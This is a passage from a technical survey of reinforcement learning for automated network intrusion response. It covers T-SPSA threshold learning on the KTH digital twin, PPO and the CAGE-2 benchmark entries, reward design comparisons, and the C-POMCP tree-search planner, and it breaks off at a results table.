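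### Learning the thresholds with T-SPSA

With the alert distributions, the simulator can produce as many episodes as training requires. Hammar and Stadler's 2022 method, T-SPSA, uses these episodes to adjust the thresholds by trial and error. SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, an older general method for improving a set of numbers when each trial gives a noisy result.

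T-SPSA stores one number θ<sub>*l*</sub> for each measure and converts it into a threshold α<sub>*l*</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ<sub>*l*</sub></sup>), which always lies between 0 and 1. It also softens the threshold slightly. At belief *b*, the defender acts with probability

P(act | *b*) = 1 / (1 + [*b*(1 − α) / (α(1 − *b*))]<sup>−20</sup>)

With a threshold of 0.75, this probability is below 1% at a belief of 0.70 and above 99% at 0.80. The policy is almost the same as a sharp threshold, but its expected reward now changes smoothly with the threshold, so the learner can follow the gradient.

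Each round of learning has four steps:

1. For each threshold, choose Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Simulate one episode with θ + *c*Δ and one with θ − *c*Δ, and call the total rewards *R*<sub>+</sub> and *R*<sub>−</sub>.
3. Estimate the slope for each threshold as *g*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*R*<sub>+</sub> − *R*<sub>−</sub>) / (2*c*Δ<sub>*i*</sub>).
4. Replace θ with θ + *ag*.

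The size of the trial change, *c*, and the size of the learning step, *a*, both shrink as learning goes on.

For example, if three thresholds start at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, with *c* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01 and Δ = (+1, −1, +1), one episode uses thresholds of 0.87, 0.59 and 0.71, and the other uses 0.71, 0.79 and 0.48. If their rewards are 60 and 52, the estimated slopes are +8, −8 and +8, and the thresholds move to 0.81, 0.68 and 0.62.

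A single estimate is crude because it attributes the difference in reward equally to every threshold, but it is right on average. For small changes, *R*<sub>+</sub> − *R*<sub>−</sub> is roughly 2*c* times the sum of each true slope multiplied by its Δ. Dividing by 2*c*Δ<sub>*i*</sub> leaves the true slope for threshold *i* plus terms from the other thresholds. These terms have random signs, so they cancel out over many rounds. A round takes two episodes however many thresholds there are, while testing each threshold separately in both directions would take six episodes for three thresholds and fourteen for seven.

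### The 2022 experiment

Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy against each of the three scripted attackers, with five runs per attacker. They compared T-SPSA with three other algorithms in the simulator.

| Algorithm | What it adjusts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-SPSA | One to three thresholds | Close to optimal within an hour, and the fastest |
| PPO | A neural network with two layers of 32 units | Close to optimal within an hour, but clearly slower than T-SPSA |
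| HSVI, a dynamic programming method for POMDPs | Bounds on the value of each belief | Did not converge in the time measured |
| Shiryaev's algorithm, a classical method for detecting a change | Nothing; it uses one threshold of 0.75 throughout | Lower reward than T-SPSA |

T-SPSA's lead over PPO is unsurprising because T-SPSA has at most three numbers to find, while PPO has 1,024 weights in the connections between its two layers alone. T-SPSA has so few because the theorem fixes the form of the policy. The result is good evidence for using such a theorem when one applies, but weaker evidence about which algorithm to choose for a problem without thresholds.

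The learned policies stopped nearly every intrusion and seldom acted before one began. They scored much higher than two simple rules, one that acted on any alert and one based on Snort's own recommendations for dropping traffic, and came close to an ideal defender that knows when the intrusion starts. Against the experienced and expert attackers, they did less well and were more likely to act too early.

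The rewards of the three policies are not directly comparable. The defender gains 1 for each step of normal service. For each step of intrusion, it loses 10 divided by the number of measures needed to stop the attacker, so it loses 10 per step against the novice and only 3.3 against the expert, who would probably do more damage in reality.

### Testing on the twin and refining the model

Each evaluation ran 500 episodes in the simulator but only five on the twin, where testing took about 12 hours per training run. The policies earned slightly less reward on the twin than in the simulator. Five episodes can reveal a large error but are too few to measure a success rate, since a policy that misses 20% of intrusions would still stop all five about a third of the time. Hammar later repeated the comparison on four kinds of task, including dividing a network into zones and restoring compromised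 servers, and again found only a small gap.

Because the same scripts generate the attacks and the client traffic in both the measurements and the test, the agreement shows that the simulator reproduces the twin, but not that the twin resembles a working company's network. Hammar has not tried the policies on a production network, for safety reasons.

When the two disagree, the designer collects more data and refits the model. Hammar gives a formula for how much a wrong model can matter. Suppose that for every state and pair of actions, the transition probabilities in the simulator differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, and that no single step can earn or cost more than β. The expected reward of a policy in the simulator then differs from its true expected reward by at most

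εγβ / (1 − γ)²

With Hammar's discount factor of 0.99, this formula gives 9,900εβ. But total rewards in such a problem lie between −100β and 100β, so they can't differ by more than 200β. The formula is therefore informative only when ε is below about 0.02. If a designer assumes a start probability of 0.02 when the true value is 0.01, ε has already reached that limit.

Hammar acknowledges that this worst case is conservative and adds an experiment on the twin, where an intrusion started with probability 0.01 per step. Policies learned in simulators with other start probabilities performed almost equally well on the twin, although those simulators predicted the policies' rewards badly. This suggests that a rough guess at the start probability is often good enough. Hammar did not vary the alert distributions, and errors in them may matter more. In the previous section's worked example, a tenfold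 change in the start probability delayed the response by one step, while an unexpectedly stealthy attacker more than doubled the average delay.

### What came from data and what came by hand

The KTH studies estimate much less of the attack model than the phrase "learned from data" may suggest.

| Element | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| States (no intrusion, intrusion, ended) | Chosen by hand |
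| Attacker's commands | Scripts written by hand |
| Start of the intrusion | Fixed at 0.01 per step in 2022; computed in 2023 as the attacker's best policy |
| Effect of the defender's measures | Set by hand |
| Costs and rewards | Set by hand |
| Alert distributions | Estimated from the twin's logs |

The effect of the defender's measures is a surprising item on this list, because the twin does revoke certificates and block traffic. In the 2023 model, the chance per step that an ongoing intrusion ends is 1/(2*l*), where *l* is the number of measures the defender has left. It is 7% before the defender has done anything and 50% when only the last measure remains. This pattern is plausible but assumed, and the learned policy depends on it. If blacklisting addresses did nothing against a particular intruder, the simulator would still reward the defender for doing it.

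Hammar estimates more of some later models from data. In one, the defender decides how many copies of a web service to run, and Hammar estimates from the twin how the number of healthy copies changes over time. In another later model, the defender decides which copies to restore, but Hammar again sets the chance of compromise by hand, at 0.2 per step plus 0.2 for each compromised neighbour. Even the estimated transitions reflect the experimenters' assumptions, because they depend on how often the emulated attacker strikes in the recordings.

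### How the estimates go wrong

The fitted distribution reflects only the attacks that were staged. The 2023 distribution for intrusions is an average over 25 commands, many of them noisy scans and password guessing. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and does little else may produce counts that look like normal operation, and the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way will then fall while the intrusion continues. Recording for more days would not help, because it would only make the estimate for the same 25 commands more precise.

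The simulator also draws each alert count independently, given whether an intrusion is under way, but real alerts come in bursts. If one harmless scan lasts for two steps, the defender treats it as two separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier worked example, two high counts in a row were enough to trigger a response.

Client traffic also drifts. The emulated clients arrive at the same average rate all day, while most companies are busier at some hours than at others. In the TP-2 example with two bell curves, suppose a busy hour doubles the normal alert count from 200 to 400. Under the old model, a count of 400 is 2.3 times as likely during an attack as without one. With a start probability of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.75, a run of such counts would make the defender act at the seventh step, after three and a half minutes, even though there is no attack. The designer could fit separate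 distributions for busy and quiet hours, but would then need enough data for each.

Hammar's 2026 refit shows how much such estimates can change. It uses the same number of measured steps and the same version of Snort's rules as the 2023 study, but it models normal operation with one bell curve instead of two, and most counts lie below 5,000 instead of 1,000. A different client load or different priority weights could have caused this. A policy with thresholds on the belief can still work after such a change, but only if the defender computes the belief from the new distributions.

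Intrusion samples are scarce on any real network because most steps contain no intrusion, but experimenters can stage as many intrusions as they like on the twin. The example script on the project page of CSLE, the software platform behind these studies, repeats a sequence of attacks 5,000 times with a start probability of 0.2, twenty times the value in the 2022 model. The resulting recordings are a sensible basis for estimating what alerts an attack causes, but not how often attacks occur.

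Even so, the samples can be sparse. The three counters of the 2022 study can take up to 601, 301 and 101 values, or about 18.3 million combinations, but Hammar and Stadler recorded only 21,000 steps. A plain table of frequencies would leave at least 99.8% of the combinations empty. If a combination appeared once during an attack and never in normal operation, the defender would be certain of an attack the next time that combination appeared. The smooth curves and the single counter of the 2023 study largely avoid this problem, but the curves' values for rare, very high counts depend more on the chosen shape than on observations.

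The labels are the hardest thing to reproduce outside the laboratory. On the twin, the experimenters know which steps are intrusions because they launched them. A company has to rely on analysts who reconstruct the incident later and may never find out when it began. Any intrusion step they miss is labelled normal. If 5% of the steps labelled normal in the earlier worked example were really intrusions, the estimated chance of a high count in normal operation would rise from 0.1 to 0.125, and the first high count would raise the belief to 0.35 instead of 0.40. That error is small. Analysts also tend to miss the quiet intrusions, which is more serious because the distribution for attacks will then describe mainly the noisy ones.

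### The CSLE platform and its data

Other researchers can repeat most of this work because the KTH group has published its tools as the Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE). The project began in 2020 under Rolf Stadler and Pontus Johnson, with support from the Swedish armed forces and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The platform has three main parts. One builds and runs the digital twins, and another runs the simulations and learning algorithms. The third is a management system that starts experiments, collects measurements and lets the user step through a policy's decisions.

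Hammar reports that CSLE includes 15 twin configurations, more than 50 simulated scenarios, 34 reinforcement learning algorithms and four algorithms for fitting models. It can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory, although the experiments used a server with 768 GB. Of the 19 platforms Hammar compares, only five, including CSLE, offer both simulation and emulation. Ten offer only simulation, so a designer using one of them needs a separate way to measure the alert distributions and test the policy on running software.

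Hammar has also released a dataset of attack statistics generated with CSLE, under a licence that lets others reuse and adapt it. Researchers can use the dataset to refit the alert distributions, try a different type of curve or train another policy without building a twin. They still have to rerun the emulation to add a new attack or a different client population.

*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a review of 89 public datasets, describes scarce data as a long-recognised obstacle to intrusion detection research. The *AIT Alert Data Set*, from the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, is one alternative to the CSLE data. It contains alerts from three detection systems in eight simulated company networks. Each simulation has 9 to 27 machines, runs for four to six days and includes a multi-stage attack. The data set would let a designer check whether a fitting method also works with detectors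 other than Snort, but its user activity is synthetic and its attacks are staged, as they are in CSLE.

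## Learning a policy by trial and error with PPO

The threshold theorem reduces the search for a policy to finding a few numbers, but it applies only if the defender takes its measures in a fixed order and chooses when to take each one. A defender that must also choose a machine and a tool needs a more flexible policy, usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights. A common way to train such a network is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

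### The policy gradient

The network receives an observation *o* and returns a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*) for every action, where θ stands for all its weights. The learner runs this policy in a simulator and then makes the actions that turned out well more likely. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights:

*g* = average over all steps of [ ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*</sub>) · *A*<sub>*t*</sub> ]

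The first factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> more likely. The second is the advantage, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that situation.

The formula contains neither the transition function *f* nor the observation function *z*. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and those given by *f* and *z*. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the other terms have zero gradient. PPO is model-free in this sense, but the simulator still uses *f* and *z* to produce the episodes that the formula averages over.

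Suppose the defender can only isolate a server or wait, and a single weight θ sets the probability of "isolate" at 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), currently 0.2. When the defender isolates, the first factor is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With an advantage of +2 and a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.16, and the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.23.

### The advantage and the critic

The learner has to estimate the advantage. It could use the total reward of the episode, but that depends heavily on luck, such as whether the attacker's first exploit happened to fail. PPO therefore usually trains two networks, or one network with two outputs. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates *V*(*o*), the reward to expect from observation *o* onwards under the current policy. After each step, the learner computes how far the outcome departed from the critic's estimate:

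δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*(*o*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *V*(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

If the critic's estimate was −5, isolating the server gave a reward of −1, and the estimate afterwards was −2, then with γ = 0.99 the difference is −1 − 1.98 + 5 = 2.02. The action turned out about 2 points better than estimated.

One such difference relies heavily on the critic, which may be wrong, especially early in training. Generalized advantage estimation adds the later differences with shrinking weights:

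*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = δ<sub>*t*</sub> + (γλ)δ<sub>*t*+1</sub> + (γλ)²δ<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first difference, while with λ = 1 it uses all the rewards in the recorded segment and is much noisier. At a typical λ of 0.95, a difference ten steps later gets a little over half the weight of the first.

### The clipped objective

Adjusting the weights many times on the same batch of simulated episodes saves simulation time, but Schulman and colleagues found that with the plain policy gradient this often leads to "destructively large policy updates". In the example above, four such adjustments would raise the probability of "isolate" above 0.3 based on one observed success.

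PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, using the ratio

ρ<sub>*t*</sub> = π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*</sub>) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

and maximises the average of

min[ ρ<sub>*t*</sub>*A*<sub>*t*</sub> , clip(ρ<sub>*t*</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*<sub>*t*</sub> ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If the probability of "isolate" rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. With an advantage of +2 and ε = 0.2, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective uses the smaller term, 2.4. That value is the same for any probability of 0.24 or higher, so raising the probability above 0.24 does not increase the objective for this sample.

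| New probability of "isolate" (old: 0.2) | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective counts | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Pushes the probability down |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Pushes the probability up |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

Because of the minimum, the objective stops increasing once a probability has moved far enough in the favourable direction, but a move in the wrong direction still counts in full, so the learner can undo it. Even with clipping, a probability can move past the limit, because all observations share the same weights and updates from other samples also change it.

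A full round of PPO has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in several copies of the simulator for a fixed number of steps.
2. Compute the advantages with the critic.
3. Go through the batch several times in small portions, raising the clipped objective and reducing the critic's squared error. Many versions add a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

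Limiting the step matters because the advantage estimates are noisy. Suppose isolating a server is a mistake, with a true advantage of −1, but single estimates have a standard deviation of 5. The average of ten estimates is positive about 26% of the time. After one such batch, a learner with no limit could raise the probability of isolating almost to 1. It would then seldom try anything else, so its next batch would contain little evidence that waiting was better. If each round can raise the probability by at most a fifth of its current value, going from 0.2 to 1 takes at least nine misleading batches in a row.

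Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the learner ended up far worse than random. With clipping, it was 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3. Most later work on network defence keeps 0.2, although nobody chose that value for handling security alerts. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping approximates an explicit limit on how much the policy may change, with little computation, and that researchers are still looking for replacements.

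### The CAGE-2 benchmark

Much of the evidence on PPO for security response comes from one simulated network, used in the second round of the *CAGE Challenge* from April to July 2022. The challenge is a series of contests run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of five countries. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the network and the entries. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines, three enterprise servers with the defender's own machine, and three operational hosts with the operational server that keeps a factory running. The attacker starts on one user machine, with a foothold the defender cannot remove, and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

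The defender receives 52 bits at each step, four for each host. Two of them record whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the host, and two record the level of access the attacker appears to have. The defender then picks one of 145 actions. Two of these, sleep and monitor, need no target. The other eleven apply to any of the 13 hosts:

- **Decoy** (eight kinds) starts a fake service that wastes the attacker's time.
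- **Analyse** inspects one host closely for traces of the attacker.
- **Remove** ends the attacker's session, but only if the attacker has not yet gained administrator rights.
- **Restore** resets the host completely and always works, at a cost.

Once the attacker has broken into a host, it normally seizes administrator rights next, and in this simulator that move never fails. The defender therefore has about one step in which the remove action, which carries no penalty, still works. A decoy takes one step to set up and usually delays the attacker by at least two.

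All rewards are zero or negative, so a perfect score is zero. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 for every ordinary host on which the attacker has administrator rights and 1 for every such server. It also loses 1 for each restore and 10 for each disruption of the operational server. The official score is the sum of the average rewards for games of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

The defender faces three scripted attackers in turn. B-line is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone. Almost every entry scored zero on this test, the best possible score.

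The simulator also had faults. *CybORG++* (2024), which presents a repaired version, reports that several defender actions did not work as intended, only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and the observations missed break-ins on some hosts far too often. Policies from the contest probably adapted to these errors, so small differences between their scores are weak evidence of which policy is better.

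### One expert for each attacker

The idea behind the winning entry came from the first CAGE contest, which used the same layout. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley and Highnam (2022) describe how their team won that contest. They trained one PPO policy against B-line and another against Meander, and each did much worse against the opponent it hadn't trained on. The policy trained against B-line scored −10.80 against B-line and −61.05 against Meander, while the policy trained against Meander scored −7.06 against Meander and −38.52 against B-line.

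They therefore added a controller, a third policy that chooses which expert acts at each step. It scored −8.43 on average, almost the same as the −8.41 of a controller that always knew the attacker. Choosing between the experts at random scored −37.6.

A written rule was enough to choose between the experts. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the CAGE-2 attackers' moves from inside the simulator and drew them as graphs. B-line and Meander differed in their first four moves. If the attacker scans two different hosts in those moves, the rule selects the Meander expert; otherwise it selects the B-line expert. The rule runs once per game, at the fourth step.

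The team from Cardiff University won CAGE-2 with the same kind of design. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025), they trained one PPO expert against B-line and another against Meander, and used a hand-written heuristic to choose between them. Their defender scored −54.57, compared with −95.47 for the organisers' PPO baseline and −3,112 for a defender that did nothing.

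### Ensembles of PPO policies

Second place went to a team at Apple that avoided identifying the attacker. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, trained many PPO policies, each with its own settings and its own mix of B-line and Meander games, and let them vote on every action. When two actions tied, the policies with better test scores counted for more. The results improved with the number of policies, although most of the gain came from the first few:

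| Defender | Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned PPO policy | −73.44 | 0.27 ms |
| Ensemble of 7 policies | −58.62 | 6.67 ms |
| Five ensembles, 37 policies in all | −57.14 | 27.8 ms |

Even the slowest is fast enough for security response, but all 37 policies must be trained. Like clipping, voting limits the influence of lucky episodes. One training run may have learned a habit from such episodes that the other runs do not share, and they can outvote it.

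According to Kiely and colleagues, of the two leading entries, the winner mostly analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it could gain administrator rights, while the large ensemble relied on decoys. PPO alone did not guarantee a good result. Five of the six entries with a single policy used it, and their average scores in 100-step games against B-line ranged from about −17 to −54. This supports Hicks and colleagues' view that the choice of algorithm is not the main bottleneck.

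### How the attack model enters

PPO received no attack model in any of these entries, but the simulator's code specifies all four parts of one. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, made the model explicit in a POMDP that they worked out from the documentation, source code and experiments. The attacker has five types of action: discover, scan, exploit, escalate and interrupt. A fixed policy π<sub>A</sub> maps the network's state to one of them. An exploit fails if its target is a decoy, and a random draw determines whether an exploit sets off an alarm.

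PPO fits a policy closely to the attacker it trains against, as the scores of Foley and Highnam's two experts show. Both experts used the same algorithm, network and reward, and only the attacker's policy π<sub>A</sub> differed in training, but each did five to six times worse against the attacker it had not trained against. A policy trained against both attackers does better overall, but Kiely and colleagues note that it does worse than each expert against the attacker that expert was trained on.

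The hierarchies also include knowledge of the attackers that was added by hand. There were exactly two active attackers, so each got its own expert, and the written rule described how to tell them apart. That made sense in a contest where the attackers were announced. On a company's network, an intruder who behaves like neither attacker would still be assigned one of the two experts.

Another experiment by Wolk and colleagues suggests how much this knowledge helped. They trained a defender that faced no false or missing alerts and always knew which attacker was present. It scored −54.73, about the same as Cardiff's −54.57, and both ensembles beat it against B-line. Its score is not a true upper limit, because they trained it with mostly default settings. But they also point to the attackers' predictability. If B-line always takes nearly the same route, a defender that has learned the route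 can do without some of the alerts.

### Handling the hidden state

Le and Stadler put the number of possible states in CAGE-2 at around 10<sup>39</sup>, far too many for a program to store a probability for each. A standard PPO network does not track these probabilities, even approximately, and chooses each action from the current observation alone. That observation is 52 bits long and leaves out useful facts, such as which decoys are already running, whether the last action worked and in what order the attacker scanned the hosts.

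The simplest remedy is to stack the last few observations into one input to the network. Stacking four gives it 208 bits instead of 52. Foley, Wang and colleagues used a window of four observations in a second controller, which learns to identify the attacker, because the attacker must make at least three moves before it can be identified. The network doesn't receive anything older than the window, which matters if the intruder waits.

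A recurrent network instead passes a list of numbers from each step to the next and learns what to keep in it. In principle, the list can retain information about a scan from an hour ago, but the network has to learn to keep that information from rewards alone. PPO can train such a network on segments of consecutive steps.

Designers can also supply the missing facts. Foley, Wang and colleagues added one bit that records whether the previous action succeeded. In another version, they replaced the 52 bits with 27 numbers, made up of one for activity and one for compromise on each host, plus the success flag. The best average reward in training against B-line improved from −13.5 to −12.2 with the extra bit and to −11.5 with the 27 numbers.

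The 52 bits are a hand-made summary. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), the simulator returns lists of processes, connections and files for each host, and a wrapper program condenses them. A company would have to write such a program for its own logs, and its choices in writing it would determine which traces of an attack the defender could detect.

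Le and Stadler go furthest by giving PPO an approximate belief. Their particle filter keeps a sample of possible network states, moves each one forward with the POMDP, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest alerts. The resulting policy outperformed Cardiff's and needed fewer training episodes. But the filter needs π<sub>A</sub> to move the states forward, so the defender still needs an explicit attack model after training. A stacked or recurrent network makes a similar assumption, because it has learned what a sequence of alerts meant when B-line or Meander caused it. That assumption is harder to inspect because it is stored in the network's weights.

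### Designing the reward

The CAGE-2 reward is dense, meaning that it penalises many states and actions at every step. A sparse reward gives a signal only when one important condition holds. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two kinds of reward, with 25 training runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes per policy. They used two simulators. Yawning Titan is abstract, and they set it up as a line of 2 to 50 machines with an attacker that attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. MiniCAGE is the repaired version of CAGE-2, and they used B-line as its only attacker.

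Bates and colleagues compared policies trained on different rewards, so they needed a measure that did not depend on those rewards. In each step, they counted the compromised machines twice, once between the attacker's move and the defender's and once at the end, and took the larger number. The usual scores miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step.

These are the results for PPO in Yawning Titan when the defender could scan, restore and place decoys, averaged over all network sizes:

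| Reward | When the defender receives it | Compromised machines | In the worst 5% of cases | Instability during training (× 10<sup>−3</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 |
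| Complex dense negative | The same, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 |

The two rewards that give a positive value for a clean network led to far fewer compromised machines, better worst-case results and much steadier training. Training with the sparse negative reward was also steady, but it produced a bad policy. That reward gives a signal only after total defeat, so even a mediocre defender soon stops receiving one. Bates and colleagues also subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network scored 0 and any other network scored −1. The resulting policies were nearly as good, so the positive sign doesn't explain the improvement.

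The gap between rewards was widest on 50 machines. When the attacker always moved first in each step, all 25 runs with each of the two better rewards found an optimal policy, with an average of 0.90 compromised machines. The dense rewards gave averages of 10 and 12.5, and none of their runs found an optimal policy. When the order of moves varied, so that the attacker sometimes acted twice in a row, every reward did badly, with averages from 18 to 33. Bates and colleagues recommend testing with varied order because real attackers do not take turns.

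However, the measure counts only compromised machines, so it favours defences that restore machines constantly. When the attacker moved first, the policies trained with the two better rewards restored a machine in every one of the 100 steps. This is optimal by that measure, but a company could hardly work while its defender did this. The lack of a penalty for restoring machines does not fully explain the advantage of these two rewards, because the plain dense reward does not penalise it either and still gave much worse results.

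In MiniCAGE the picture is more mixed:

| Average per 100-step episode, unless stated | Sparse positive | Default CAGE-2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Administrator access on user hosts | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Administrator access on enterprise servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Administrator access on the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
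| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restore actions | 66 | 86 |

The default reward partly explains the results in its column. The penalty for a restore is 1, the same as for ten steps with a compromised user host, so repairing a user host seldom seems worthwhile. The defender lets the attacker reach the enterprise servers and restores those instead, 57 times per episode. The sparse policy keeps the attacker among the user hosts and restores less often, even though it receives no penalty for restoring.

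Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards give more effective and less risky defenders. The Yawning Titan results support this well, but the MiniCAGE results support it only partly. In MiniCAGE, the average improved by less than a tenth, the worst cases became worse, and results varied more between training runs. The sparse policy also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might fix this, and they consider it untenable in practice to sacrifice the enterprise servers to protect one target. That sacrifice might still be worthwhile for a factory that loses a day's production at every disruption.

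Each MiniCAGE policy trained for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. Wolk and colleagues cite a small virtual network where one episode took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, training would take a year or more, so it has to be done in a simulator, as it was at KTH. The sparse positive reward would also be hard to use outside a simulator, because it depends on knowing for certain that no machine is compromised.

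## Planning with a model compared with PPO on the same network

PPO does nearly all its computing during training and then picks each action almost instantly. A planner can skip the training and instead use a model to compare possible futures before every action. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) built such a planner, C-POMCP (causal partially observable Monte Carlo planning), and compared it with Cardiff's winning PPO defender. At each step, C-POMCP estimates the hidden state of the network, discards actions that cannot help, and uses simulation to search through sequences of the remaining actions.

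The model used for planning was written from the benchmark's source code. Each host has an intrusion state (unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or under full "root" control), a service that either works or does not, and a list of running decoys. A set of functions describes how these change with the attacker's action, the defender's action and chance.

### A particle filter for the belief

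CAGE-2 has far too many states for an exact belief update. A particle filter represents the belief by *M* sample states, called particles, each of which is a complete guess about the network. C-POMCP uses 1,000. After the defender's action *a* and the new observation *o*, the filter performs two operations:

1. Move every particle forward with the model: s̄<sup>(*i*)</sup> ~ P(· | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub><sup>(*i*)</sup>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)
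2. Draw *M* new particles from the moved ones, picking each with probability proportional to P(*o*<sub>*t*</sub> | s̄<sup>(*i*)</sup>)

The estimated belief in a state *s* is then the share of particles in that state:

*b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) ≈ (number of particles in *s*) / *M*

In the earlier two-state example, an attack starts with probability 0.1 per step, and a high alert count has probability 0.6 during an attack and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose all 1,000 particles start without an attack. After the first operation, about 100 contain one. If the count is high, these 100 have a combined weight of 100 × 0.6 = 60, and the other 900 have 900 × 0.1 = 90. About 400 of the new particles therefore contain an attack, which matches the exact belief of 0.40. The estimate varies randomly by about 0.03 between runs.

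More particles bring the estimate closer to the exact belief under the model, but they don't correct errors in the model itself. If the attacker does something the model rules out, the alerts may have zero probability under every particle. All the weights are then zero, and the filter cannot resample.

### A causal graph that rules out useless actions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In CAGE-2, for example, arrows lead from the attacker's action and the decoys to a host's intrusion state, and from there to the reward. If no path leads from an action to a later reward, the planner can ignore that action. Analysing a host in the last step of a game is one such action, because the defender has no time left to use what it learns.

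The formal test keeps a set of interventions only if it could be the best choice in some model with the same graph, and if no smaller part of it would always do equally well. Applying this test exactly is at least as hard as solving the whole POMDP. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler therefore approximate it by looking at two consecutive steps and assuming a simple base policy afterwards. In CAGE-2, this rules out:

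- starting a decoy that is already running
- removing malware from, or restoring, a host that is not compromised according to the belief
- analysing, or placing a decoy on, a host that is compromised according to the belief

These exclusions shrink the search tree by 90–95%. An experienced administrator could probably have written the same list in a few minutes. The graph adds a reason for each exclusion, which is useful because a hand-written rule may exclude a good action by mistake. But the approximation is guaranteed to be exact only if the base policy is already optimal, and the experiments use a base policy of doing nothing.

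### Monte Carlo tree search

With 145 actions, there are over three million sequences of three actions, even before counting the alerts that may arrive between them. Monte Carlo tree search samples these sequences and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones. Each node of the tree is a possible history of actions and observations, and each simulation has four stages:

1. **Selection:** draw a particle as the starting state and follow the tree downwards, choosing an action at every node.
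2. **Expansion:** at the edge of the tree, add nodes for the possible next actions.
3. **Rollout:** simulate four more steps with the base policy. Anything later counts as zero.
4. **Update:** include the total reward in the average of every node on the path.

During selection, the planner chooses the action whose node *h*′ has the highest upper confidence bound:

*J*(*h*′) + *c* · √( ln *N*(*h*) / *N*(*h*′) )

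*J*(*h*′) is the average reward of the *N*(*h*′) simulations that passed through *h*′, and *N*(*h*) is the number that passed through its parent node, *h*. The second term, scaled by the constant *c* = 0.5, is a bonus for actions that the planner has seldom tried.

Suppose the planner has visited a node 100 times. Restoring a server averages −3.0 over 80 tries, and analysing it averages −3.2 over four. Adding their bonuses of 0.12 and 0.54 gives bounds of −2.88 and −2.66, so the planner tries analysing next. If the average for analysing stays at −3.2, its bound falls below the bound for restoring after eight more tries, and the planner returns to restoring.

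When the search time runs out, the defender takes the action with the best average. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler prove that this choice converges to an optimal one as the search time and the number of particles grow without limit, provided the pruning is exact. They therefore call the method "provably optimal", but the experiments used approximate pruning and at most 30 seconds of search and 1,000 particles.

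### Scores and computing time

These are the average rewards in games of 100 steps, with standard deviations over three random seeds:

| Defender | Training | Time per decision | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
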